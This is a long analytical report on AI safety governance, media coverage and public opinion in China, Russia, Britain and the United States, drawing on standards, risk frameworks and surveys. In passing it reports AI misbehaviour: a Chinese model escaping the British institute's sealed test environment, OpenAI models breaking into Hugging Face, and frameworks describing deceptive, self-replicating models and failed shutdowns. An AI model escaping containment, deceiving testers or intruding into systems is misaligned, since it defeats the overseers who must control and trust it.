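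The content programme is based on the generative AI standard, which lists 31 risks and took effect in November 2025. A set of sample questions, co-written by one of the standard's main drafters, shows what the political tests involve. According to China Media Project, the set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". To try one of the set's topics, project researcher Alex Colville asked three Chinese chatbots in English for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's model recommended some, along with official initiatives.

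Two companion standards apply the same 31 risks to the data companies use to train their models. One of them covers the labels people attach to a model's answers to teach it which ones are good, a common alignment method. According to *AI Safety in China*, companies must train a model on at least 200 "security" examples for each risk, or at least 6,200 in all. The final version cut the required share of security labels from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, so the authorities were willing to lighten the burden on developers.

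An early technical document behind the main standard also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage from the national standard and never restored it. All three standards are officially only "recommended", but in practice a company needs to follow them because it must submit its keyword lists and test data when it registers a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

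Loss of control appeared in the risk framework instead. The first version, from September 2024, mentioned an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found these newer concerns alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In the third version, published on 14 September 2026, TC260 calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks and for vigilance about AI that improves itself, but still makes innovation the first priority.

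Companies have less reason to follow the framework than the content standard. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (translated: "News 1+1: AI *Anquan* Governance, Upgraded Again!"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said the framework isn't compulsory. He compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and thought that following it would also win customers' trust. A model that answers every political question correctly but deceives its testers could therefore meet the content standard and fall short of only the voluntary framework.

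A China Media Project article disputed that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Among those it criticized was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The content standard supports the criticism, but the third framework, published a year after the article, supports Clark because it describes deceptive models and failed shutdowns much as American laboratories do. Both documents are part of Chinese policy, but only the content standard is effectively mandatory.

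Chinese commentators don't necessarily treat protecting social stability and preventing human extinction as separate programmes. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the second framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. A Western reader may think this list mixes censorship with the prevention of extinction, but a Party official may see them as the same job at different scales.

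### How urgent is loss of control?

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. *AI Safety in China* summarises the results.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
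| Serious harm that current systems already cause | High | High | Not given | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Fairly low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness or loss of control of human-level AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |
| AI uses still at the trial stage | Not given | Not given | Not given | Low |

Ranking the risks by expected deaths could produce a different order. If loss of control had a 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be ten million deaths, far more than any leak of chatbot data could cause. CAICT evidently gave more weight to risks that are likely soon, but it still recommended monitoring loss of control over the long term and preparing for it.

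The ranking may also be out of date. CAICT published it eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the September 2026 framework describes such incidents as having already happened. But they are much less serious than a permanent loss of control over human-level AI, so CAICT could keep its ranking without contradicting itself.

CAICT's own tests reflect its priorities. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The translation newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", whereas the update for early 2025 covered only made-up answers. The newsletter also found "value alignment lapses" listed under unknown risks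 in a CAICT report. CAICT was therefore testing for something like misalignment in the spring of 2024, but by the following year it seems to have treated the subject as a question for the future.

Reuters gave a more urgent picture on 14 September 2026, concluding in an article carried by The Straits Times that the Chinese authorities consider loss of control serious enough to plan for. Its evidence included May guidelines that require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and that leave final decisions to users. The Foreign Ministry's lead official on AI, Sun Xiaobo, had also said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. This evidence covers what officials have written and promised, but not how often anyone checks that developers can stop their agents, or what happens to those that can't.

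### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents.

The idea of a national AI safety institute surfaced publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers said they would welcome one. The following month the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks they meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own institutes, and some claimed on their websites to represent China. That September Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide naming a future national network. The network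 launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

The result is a coalition of existing organisations. Tsinghua University is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control medium to low, therefore belongs to a body that emphasises catastrophic risk. Zeng, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, helped build it. Yao had told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

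The Chinese institution's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. It didn't test models itself, though several of its members did. Fu wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government supported it.

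The China AI Safety and Development Association puts "safety" before "development" in its English name, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The document from the Paris launch contains a similar difference. The English text says countries are willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese text says "AI development and safety governance" (translated). But the most alarming language, about AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, appears in both versions.

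Singer and colleagues think the experts are sincerely worried, and that the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. The lack of staff and testing fits this explanation. Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to give an early sign of the association's domestic influence. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The session gave AI safety a prominent platform in China but created no new power to inspect models.

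### Who works on AI *bezopasnost* in Russia?

Russia has an industry code of ethics and a partly official effort to protect AI systems from attack. It doesn't appear to have a body that tests frontier models for loss of control.

The *AI Ethics Code* belongs to the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies. According to its text, the code is voluntary, has no legal force and applies only to civil uses. It therefore doesn't cover the military uses that Putin mentioned in November. Its signatories include Sberbank, Yandex, VK and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom.

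The Russian state lends the AI code of ethics prestige. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at a September 2024 ceremony attended by the head of a department in the presidential administration. The Foreign Ministry has hosted a meeting of the committee on AI ethics. The AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* reports that 33 organisations from 22 countries, including Cuba, Ethiopia and India, signed in 2025. These numbers show that the code is easy to join, but not that any signatory has changed a product because of it.

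The Consortium for Research on the *Bezopasnost* of AI Technologies does more technical work. A. M. Shoitov of the digital ministry described its tasks in a May 2025 talk subtitled "Ban It or Learn to Work with It?" (translated). The ministry was using material from the consortium and the Academy of Cryptography to list threats to critical infrastructure and government systems, and planned to test the list in Tatarstan, Novosibirsk and Sakhalin. The consortium had a catalogue of 61 threats to software that uses machine learning, with 141 countermeasures. It had also received a draft plan for a state register of trusted AI products.

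Padaryan chairs a working group on secure development that seems to belong to the consortium. The members he lists include the digital ministry, the Academy of Cryptography, the bank VTB, several universities and many of Russia's cybersecurity companies. The group is well suited to tasks like protecting a bank's chatbot from hackers, but most of its corporate members sell cybersecurity and don't build frontier models.

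By 2026 some of this work had become official. Anton Basharin, who leads another of the consortium's groups, presented a method for testing AI systems that FSTEC, a federal security regulator, approved on 12 April. Its 117 requirements cover software, data and models at every stage from collecting data to running AI agents. In the terms Zhao borrowed from Bloomfield and Rushby, the method mostly serves to protect the system from its environment. A tester could use it to check whether an attacker had poisoned a hospital's model, but it seems much less suited to checking whether the model was hiding its own abilities.

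### Britain and America drop "safety"

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. Its plans included testing whether a language model would help a novice launch a cyberattack. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Four months later the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

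The new names reflected political change. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's order on AI within hours of taking office, and the American institute's founding director resigned soon after. Singer and colleagues still saw some reason for optimism, because the renamed centre kept many of its functions. They interpreted such name changes, including China's hesitation between "association" and "network", as deliberate attempts to please different audiences.

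The American centre's consortium also changed its name. In February 2024 NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the institute, published the first members of its "AI Safety Institute Consortium". The current list is headed "NIST AI Consortium" and has eight organisations under the letter A, down from 22 in 2024. Anthropic, Apple and the testing group Apollo Research are still listed, but a trade union institute and a university business school are not. NIST may have asked members to sign up again, so the shorter list is weak evidence of a loss of interest in safety.

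Chinese and Russian readers could notice the American renaming more easily than the British one. The British change from "Safety" to "Security" can disappear in translation because each language usually uses one word for both, whereas "Standards and Innovation" translates into either language without any word for safety. A Chinese newspaper could therefore accurately report that the American institute had dropped *anquan* ("safety" or "security") from its name while the British one had kept it.

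No known study has compared how newspapers covered the two changes. Reuters used the British institute's new name in its September article without mentioning the old one. That is normal for a news agency 19 months after the change, but someone who read only that article would not learn that the institute's stated purpose had shifted.

### Which institutions appear in the news?

The British institute gets international news coverage partly because it produces results journalists can report. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of the sealed environment where the institute was testing it. The Straits Times reported this in an article about China's preparations for loss of control over AI. The article mentioned the British institute and the Chinese internet regulator, but not CnAISDA.

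The third risk framework came out on the same day. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) (translated: "*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* Published") credits TC260, the CAC and two research centres, but doesn't mention the association either. The text came from the regulator's WeChat account, so the regulator probably chose which institutions to name. Two days later, China Daily's English-language *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed the framework to "the Chinese government", which made a standards committee's voluntary guidance sound more authoritative.

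Other Chinese work on frontier risks does reach the press. *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper both covered Concordia AI's platform for tracking the risks of leading models, according to Concordia's own newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Official attention is less certain. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, experts led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a report on threats to human survival. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety.

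In Russia, the business newspaper *Kommersant* covered AI safety institutions in an article of 11 November 2026 without mentioning a Russian one. It reported on an assessment by AI100, a long-term study at Stanford University, whose researchers complained that summits and declarations were fragmented and had no legal force. They also thought that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits, and that only cooperation between the United States and China could produce rules. The article's source was the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri*. As Russian law requires, the article also noted that the authorities have labelled Stanford an "undesirable organisation".

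According to the headline, a "five-year cycle" (translated) of talks on AI *bezopasnost* had brought no progress. The five-year figure seems to be a mistake, because the article dates the talks from the British summit of 2023, three years earlier. Five years is the time since AI100's previous report.

An article about American and Chinese diplomacy is unlikely to mention the AI Alliance or the consortium, so their absence from it proves little. Goncharova's team found ethics and *bezopasnost* among the themes of RIA Novosti's Telegram channel in 2024, and news of the ethics code would fit there. No known study counts how often newspapers in any of the three languages mention these institutions. Judging from a handful of articles, the British institute seems the most visible internationally and the Russian consortium the least.

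## What do the three publics think?

People in China are far more favourable to AI than Americans are, and Russians seem to fall somewhere in between. But this ranking is based mostly on surveys about AI in general, and someone who likes chatbots may still fear that a future system will escape control. Fewer pollsters ask directly about human survival, and the clearest recent example of a poll that does is from the United States.

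### China and the United States in two global surveys

Most comparisons between Chinese and American opinion come from two large surveys. One is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The other is by the polling company Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI. The table gives the figures usually quoted from them.

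| Survey | Dates | Sample | Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Ipsos | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | Above 85% | Below 45% |

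Both surveys show a wide gap between the two countries, but their results for China differ by more than 16 points. The wording probably explains part of that difference. "Drawbacks" is milder than "risks", and "products and services" brings to mind a translation app rather than a weapon or a superintelligence. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content.

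The dates of the surveys may also matter. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, as the Melbourne survey was ending, and the model's success caused an outburst of national pride in China. Ipsos began its survey two months later.

Both figures also depend on who answered. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys like Melbourne's can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they took age and education into account, but this adjustment can't correct for every difference between people who join online panels and those who don't. Ipsos supplied its Chinese results separately, and Stanford's charts show 31 countries, one more than the official total, so the Chinese respondents may not be among the 23,216.

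We can infer little about people's fear of AI from even very optimistic survey answers. Across all the countries in the Ipsos survey, 59 per cent of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52 per cent said AI products made them nervous, so at least 11 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Respondents in China were among the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. But Ipsos asked whether AI products and services made people nervous, so a Chinese respondent who enjoyed using DeepSeek but worried about extinction could truthfully have said no.

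Many respondents may also have had only a vague idea of what they were judging. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the people in the Melbourne survey didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used.

### Do Americans and Britons fear extinction?

In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 38 per cent of Americans said they were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

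That is a fair summary as long as "a risk" can be a small one. Quinnipiac measured concern, not how likely people thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent may still be very concerned, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. The word "potentially" also makes it easier to express concern. The 73 per cent total therefore can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10 per cent. Quinnipiac asked its question in the month Coxon's resignation made extinction national news, so the result may partly reflect temporary alarm.

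Other surveys show that Americans' view of AI is negative in general. Roser compares five surveys of randomly chosen respondents and leaves out polls that anyone can join, which he distrusts. He cites one such poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent agreed.

| Pollster, 2026 | Sample | Negative | Positive |
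|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 adults, by telephone | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Pew, June | 3,488 adults, online | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults, online | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

The shares differ mainly because the questions differ. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 37 per cent chose it. This may also explain why concern appears higher in a CNN poll that RIA Novosti reported on 24 September. Three quarters of the Americans in that poll felt more fear and concern than hope and excitement about AI. If Pew had removed its middle answer and those respondents had split evenly, about 70 per cent would have been counted as concerned. CNN's figure therefore isn't good evidence that fear jumped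 after the September warnings.

Americans also want more control over AI, though pollsters seldom ask in a way that separates a slowdown from ordinary regulation. In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI* (2026). According to the Russian news site APN, 63 per cent of them thought AI was advancing too fast and 67 per cent doubted that the government could regulate it effectively. In August, researchers at Rutgers University found that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent wanted as little as possible to promote innovation (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). Respondents could have chosen strict regulation because they feared human extinction or because they feared that software would reject their job applications.

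The polling company YouGov came closer to asking about a halt in January 2025, when it found that about 60 per cent of Britons favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the poll, and people answering an online question about a ban don't have to consider what they might lose by it. Even so, the result suggests that September's bill to ban superintelligence was closer to public opinion than its poor prospects imply.

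### Students at two Chinese universities

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, is one of the few surveys in China to ask about existential risk. It covers a very unusual group, students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. The researchers based their questions mainly on an American poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, and also drew on work by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng Yi founded.

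The students were more optimistic about AI's benefits than worried about its harms, and ranked AI low among the threats to human existence. This is surprising, because several of the scientists who warn most loudly about catastrophe work at Tsinghua. Their warnings seem to have had less effect on campus than their prominence abroad would suggest. But the researchers did the survey well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before *People's Daily* printed its interview with Zeng, so current students may think differently.

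The researchers recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums that are each open only to current members of one university. They paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat and checked IP addresses, which kept out bots and stopped people from answering twice. These measures could also have made students more cautious, since a WeChat account is normally tied to its owner's real identity.

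The students also don't represent China as a whole. They are young, very well educated and likely to benefit from the growth of AI, and some will help build it. A farmer in Gansu or a delivery rider in Chengdu might be more afraid of AI, or might never have thought about extinction. The students' answers are more useful as a hint of what the next generation of Chinese engineers and officials might think.

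### Russia

Neither global survey, the Melbourne researchers' survey of 47 countries or the Ipsos survey, includes Russia. APN's summary of a Pew survey of 37 countries, published in September 2026, mentions neither Russia nor China.

The best substitute is a survey by VTsIOM, Russia's state-owned polling company, which copied Pew's questions. It reported the results in *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* (2026) (translated: "AI That Worries (Americans) and Excites (Russians)"). According to the state news agency Prime, VTsIOM surveyed 1,600 adults online on 9 and 10 May 2026 and compared their answers with those of 5,023 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in June 2025.

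| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 25% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned | 21% | 10% |
| Consider AI's benefits to society high | 41% | 25% |
| Consider AI's risks to society high | 52% | 57% |
| Would keep AI out of governing the country | 59% | 60% |
| Use AI almost constantly | 19% | 5% |

*Argumenty Nedeli* summed this up in the headline "Russians Fear Artificial Intelligence Less than Americans" (translated). The first row supports the headline, but the fourth hardly does. Russians were half as likely as Americans to feel more concerned than excited, yet almost as likely to consider the risks high. Someone who sees both large risks and large benefits will probably choose the middle answer to the question about feelings, as 47 per cent of the Russians did. Russians differ from Americans mainly in expecting more good from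 AI.

The American figures are not recent, but this matters little here, because the share of Americans who told Pew they were concerned had risen only from 50 to 52 per cent by June 2026. The difference between the samples matters more. VTsIOM recruits its online panel by phoning random mobile numbers, according to its *Opinion Monitoring* (2026), which is much better than letting anyone join. But the survey leaves out Russians who don't use the internet, many of them elderly, whereas Pew's sample represents all American adults.

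*Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), a survey published by VTsIOM in July 2026, found that 67 per cent of Russians wanted AI used only in some areas of life, 19 per cent wanted it everywhere and 9 per cent nowhere. Only 6 per cent thought AI could already make decisions that conform to ethical and moral norms, and a third thought it never would. Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VTsIOM, told the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that AI lacked an inner criterion of truth and could not answer for the consequences of its decisions. He took the results as a sign that people understood the technology's current limits rather well.

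The most widely repeated Russian figure comes from a November survey, in which 80 per cent said that in important matters, such as medicine or finance, AI should help people but not decide for them. Another 13 per cent would give AI simple tasks and leave difficult ones to humans. Just 2 per cent would let AI decide by itself, and only after someone had checked that it was reliable.

Sberbank and Rambler&Co, the media group that includes Lenta.ru, produced this poll for RIA Novosti. Prime published it on the morning of 26 November, a few hours before Putin spoke at Sberbank's AI conference. Prime didn't say how many people responded or how the pollsters found them. That evening Lenta.ru added the 80 per cent figure to its report on Putin's speech and credited it only to "a sociological study" (translated). It didn't tell readers that the figure came from its own parent company and Sberbank,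 one of Russia's largest AI developers.

The finding is still believable, because it fits VTsIOM's results and the American ones. Rutgers found a similar attitude in the United States, where people were fairly comfortable with a role for AI as long as it didn't make the final decision. The finding also isn't flattering to Sberbank, and neither is the same poll's finding that 43 per cent expect AI to make life harder within five years. When asked what would increase trust, more than a third of respondents chose being able to reach a human specialist at any time, and 24 per cent chose published results of independent tests.

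Someone who wants a doctor to approve a chatbot's diagnosis may simply think that chatbots make mistakes, so the 80 per cent does not measure fear that AI will escape control. The answer also assumes that people will be able to keep the final decision, which researchers like Hubinger doubt in the case of superintelligence.

Sberbank's other research is more positive. In July, Nechaev (2026) reported that over 80% of Russians support the development of AI, citing six years of monitoring by the bank's laboratory (*Отношение к ИИ. Более 80% россиян поддерживают его развитие*, "Attitudes to AI: Over 80% of Russians Support Its Development"). If both of the bank's findings are right, more than a fifth of Russians support the development of AI and also expect it to make their lives harder. People may consistently hold both views if they think their country can't do without the technology, and Putin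 has made a similar argument.

### Would people tell a pollster what they think?

People in China and Russia have reasons to be careful when pollsters ask for their opinions. They may fear, rightly or not, that the pollster will pass on their answers. Some refuse to take part, some say they don't know, and others give the answer they think the authorities want. Any of these responses could make the public look more content than it is.

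A *list experiment* partly avoids this problem by asking people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Suppose researchers divide 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have visited Moscow". The other sees the same four plus "I think the government is developing AI recklessly". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent agreed with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which individuals did. If only 15 per cent agree when a pollster asks directly, the other 15 per cent are presumably hiding their opinion.

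The disadvantage is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If answers in each group typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error on the 30 per cent is

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09

or about nine points either way. For a direct question to all 2,000 people it would be about two. A list experiment of this size could detect widespread concealment but would easily miss a small amount.

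Political scientists have used the method in both countries to study support for the leadership. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) added lists to surveys run in early 2015 by the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster. Its estimates of Putin's support were within ten percentage points of the direct answers, so most of the support seemed genuine at that time. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found much more concealment. When asked directly, over 90 per cent of Chinese people usually say they support the government. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent, and the true figure may be even lower because some people may not trust the lists either.

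If Chinese answers about AI were as inflated as answers about the government can be, the 34-point gap between China and the United States in the Melbourne survey could almost disappear. The AI surveys described above can't rule this out because they all used direct questions.

The effect is probably smaller for AI, though. Saying you dislike a chatbot is much less dangerous than saying you dislike the Communist Party. Fear of losing control of AI isn't obviously a forbidden opinion in China either, since Xi has called for AI to remain under human control. People would have more reason to hide a belief that the Party's AI policy is reckless, which is why the imaginary experiment above uses that statement. Indonesians, who can criticise their government's technology policy far more freely than Chinese people can, were also among the most excited respondents in the Ipsos survey.

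Russians seem willing to give pollsters unwelcome answers about AI. Over half told a state-owned polling company that the risks were high, and 59 per cent said they would not allow AI to help govern the country, although Putin wants it used widely.

People may also sincerely hold an opinion because they have seen only one side of the argument. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value for this reason. A list experiment can't solve this problem, because people who have never read a serious criticism of their government's AI policy have nothing to conceal.

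### Does media coverage change opinion?

The strongest evidence that media coverage can change people's concerns about AI comes from an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or described its benefits. People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but respondents in general still worried more about present harms than about extinction.

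This experiment shows that headlines can cause concern, because the researchers decided at random who saw which ones. But they measured concern soon after people read the headlines. In ordinary life, readers forget headlines, see others that contradict them, or never click on stories about the subject. The participants were also British and American, so a Russian reader who distrusts the newspapers, or a Chinese reader who sees the same warning with the section on China removed, could react differently.

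Opinion over several years gives a more mixed picture. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows how many adults were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The 2023 jump in concern followed ChatGPT's release, after which Ryazanov's team found many more articles on AI and more talk of danger. Coverage may have caused some of the concern, but people were also trying the chatbots themselves and hearing about them from colleagues and children. Editors may also have printed more warnings because their readers were already worried. Concern then stayed level for three years while coverage continued. Pew did its latest survey in June, before the September warnings, so the series can't yet show whether they had any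 effect.

Russian attitudes have been even steadier. In both 2023 and 2026, VTsIOM found 67 per cent in favour of using AI only in some areas. But support for compulsory labels on AI-made products and images rose from 69 to 77 per cent, so people may have become more interested in particular protections without changing their minds about AI as a whole.

Differences between American parties are also weak evidence that people don't simply absorb what their media tell them. In Allaham's 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their harm reports than left-leaning ones did. Yet in Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 49 per cent of Republicans. The evidence is weak because Pew's question was not about extinction and the study's right-leaning sample contained few American articles.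 Republicans may also have listened to Trump and Vance instead of these outlets.

Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time and recording what they read. The Russian project by HSE and ROMIR already does part of this. It combines a survey with an analysis of media messages, and ROMIR reports that 81.2 per cent of first-year respondents took part again in the second year. If the researchers also asked respondents which news sites and Telegram channels they followed, they could check whether people who saw more stories about machine uprisings became more afraid of AI than those who saw fewer.

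## Why do the three discussions differ?

Media in all three languages reported the extinction warnings of September 2026, but Chinese and Russian outlets write more favourably about AI in general. They usually report warnings of catastrophe as news from America and seldom ask whether their own country should slow down. Chinese officials and state newspapers also treated Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as an attack on China.

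There are four main explanations, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Political control | Censors remove warnings, or at least criticism of the state's own AI policy. Freer media in the same language write differently. |
| Position in the race | Countries that are behind reject calls to slow down, and countries that are ahead are more open to them. |
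| Supply of sources | Outlets report catastrophe as foreign news until local laboratories produce their own whistleblowers. |
| Experience and culture | People are optimistic wherever technology has brought growth, whatever the political system. Local stories about machines are friendlier. |

### Political control

In a Lawfare article, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang offers political control as an explanation. In the United States, courts, companies, journalists, campaigners and local communities all push AI policy in different directions, while in China the state sets the goal. Chinese experts may advise and citizens may complain, but Wang argues that they can't form independent centres of pressure.

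Some of Wang's evidence is about censorship. The Chinese state has censored articles that urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019. More recently she warned that a proposed national online ID system would expand state control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Apparently before this, a month before the Party's 20th congress in 2022, all the posts vanished from her account on the microblog Weibo, which had more than 400,000 followers. Stella Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported at the time that it was unclear how or why.

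Wang also argues that some people in China never get the chance to speak. In the United States, parents sue chatbot companies over their children's suicides, labour groups oppose monitoring at work, and environmentalists challenge data centres. Wang finds little of this in China, because since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. A Chinese court did recently rule that a company couldn't fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and the case was widely discussed. But the employee could not have started an independent union to campaign for others in his position.

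Company founders are careful too. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews, and the head of the robot maker Unitree always says he builds humanoids because they make money. Wang thinks they learned this caution from cases like that of Alibaba founder Jack Ma, who disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. Their caution affects the discussion of catastrophic risk because the most effective American warnings came from company insiders. A Chinese engineer who published warnings like Jacob Coxon's seven posts would risk losing more than unvested shares.

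Wang's censorship cases, however, concern surveillance, foreign competition and creative work, not warnings about extinction or loss of control. Duff's sources and Zeng Yi's interview in *People's Daily* show that such warnings circulate widely in China, and the passages Chinese writers cut from Western essays were mostly about the Communist Party and the rivalry with the United States. Political control is therefore a good explanation for why Chinese readers seldom see their own government blamed, but a poor one for why they would be less afraid of extinction.

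A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, illustrates how censorship can affect what Chinese writers say about AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of the post, which went viral in September. Liu imagined two possible futures, communism or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources. He broke off his description of communism because he feared that it wouldn't get past the censors. He then described the dystopia freely and compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post was still online five days later, and several prominent outlets had covered it sympathetically. A single post is weak evidence, however, and censors have an obvious reason to tolerate an attack on an American company.

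Wang's defenders could reply, perhaps correctly, that the authorities allow talk of extinction only because nobody in China acts on it. Activists have protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and a similar protest outside DeepSeek's would test official tolerance much more than another translated essay.

### Falling behind in the race

If every company stopped improving its models, the company with the best model would stay ahead. People who are behind therefore have a reason to distrust calls to slow down, even if they believe AI is dangerous.

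Amodei's wish to keep China behind gave them another reason. Some analysts already see American export controls on advanced chips as a slowdown forced on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that Amodei's proposal therefore looked hypocritical from China.

The *Global Times* treated two American warnings very differently within a week. On 9 September it reported Coxon's fear of extinction at length and fairly neutrally. By 14 September it was calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Coxon had criticised American companies, whereas Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese ones. The editorial still acknowledged the danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control".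 The foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" was specifically a response to Amodei's warning about the dangers of Chinese-made AI, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

This supports the race explanation, but the two texts differ in other ways. One is a news report and the other an editorial, and editorials are supposed to be opinionated. Amodei is also a prominent critic of the Communist Party, so a newspaper under Party control might have attacked him even if China had been ahead.

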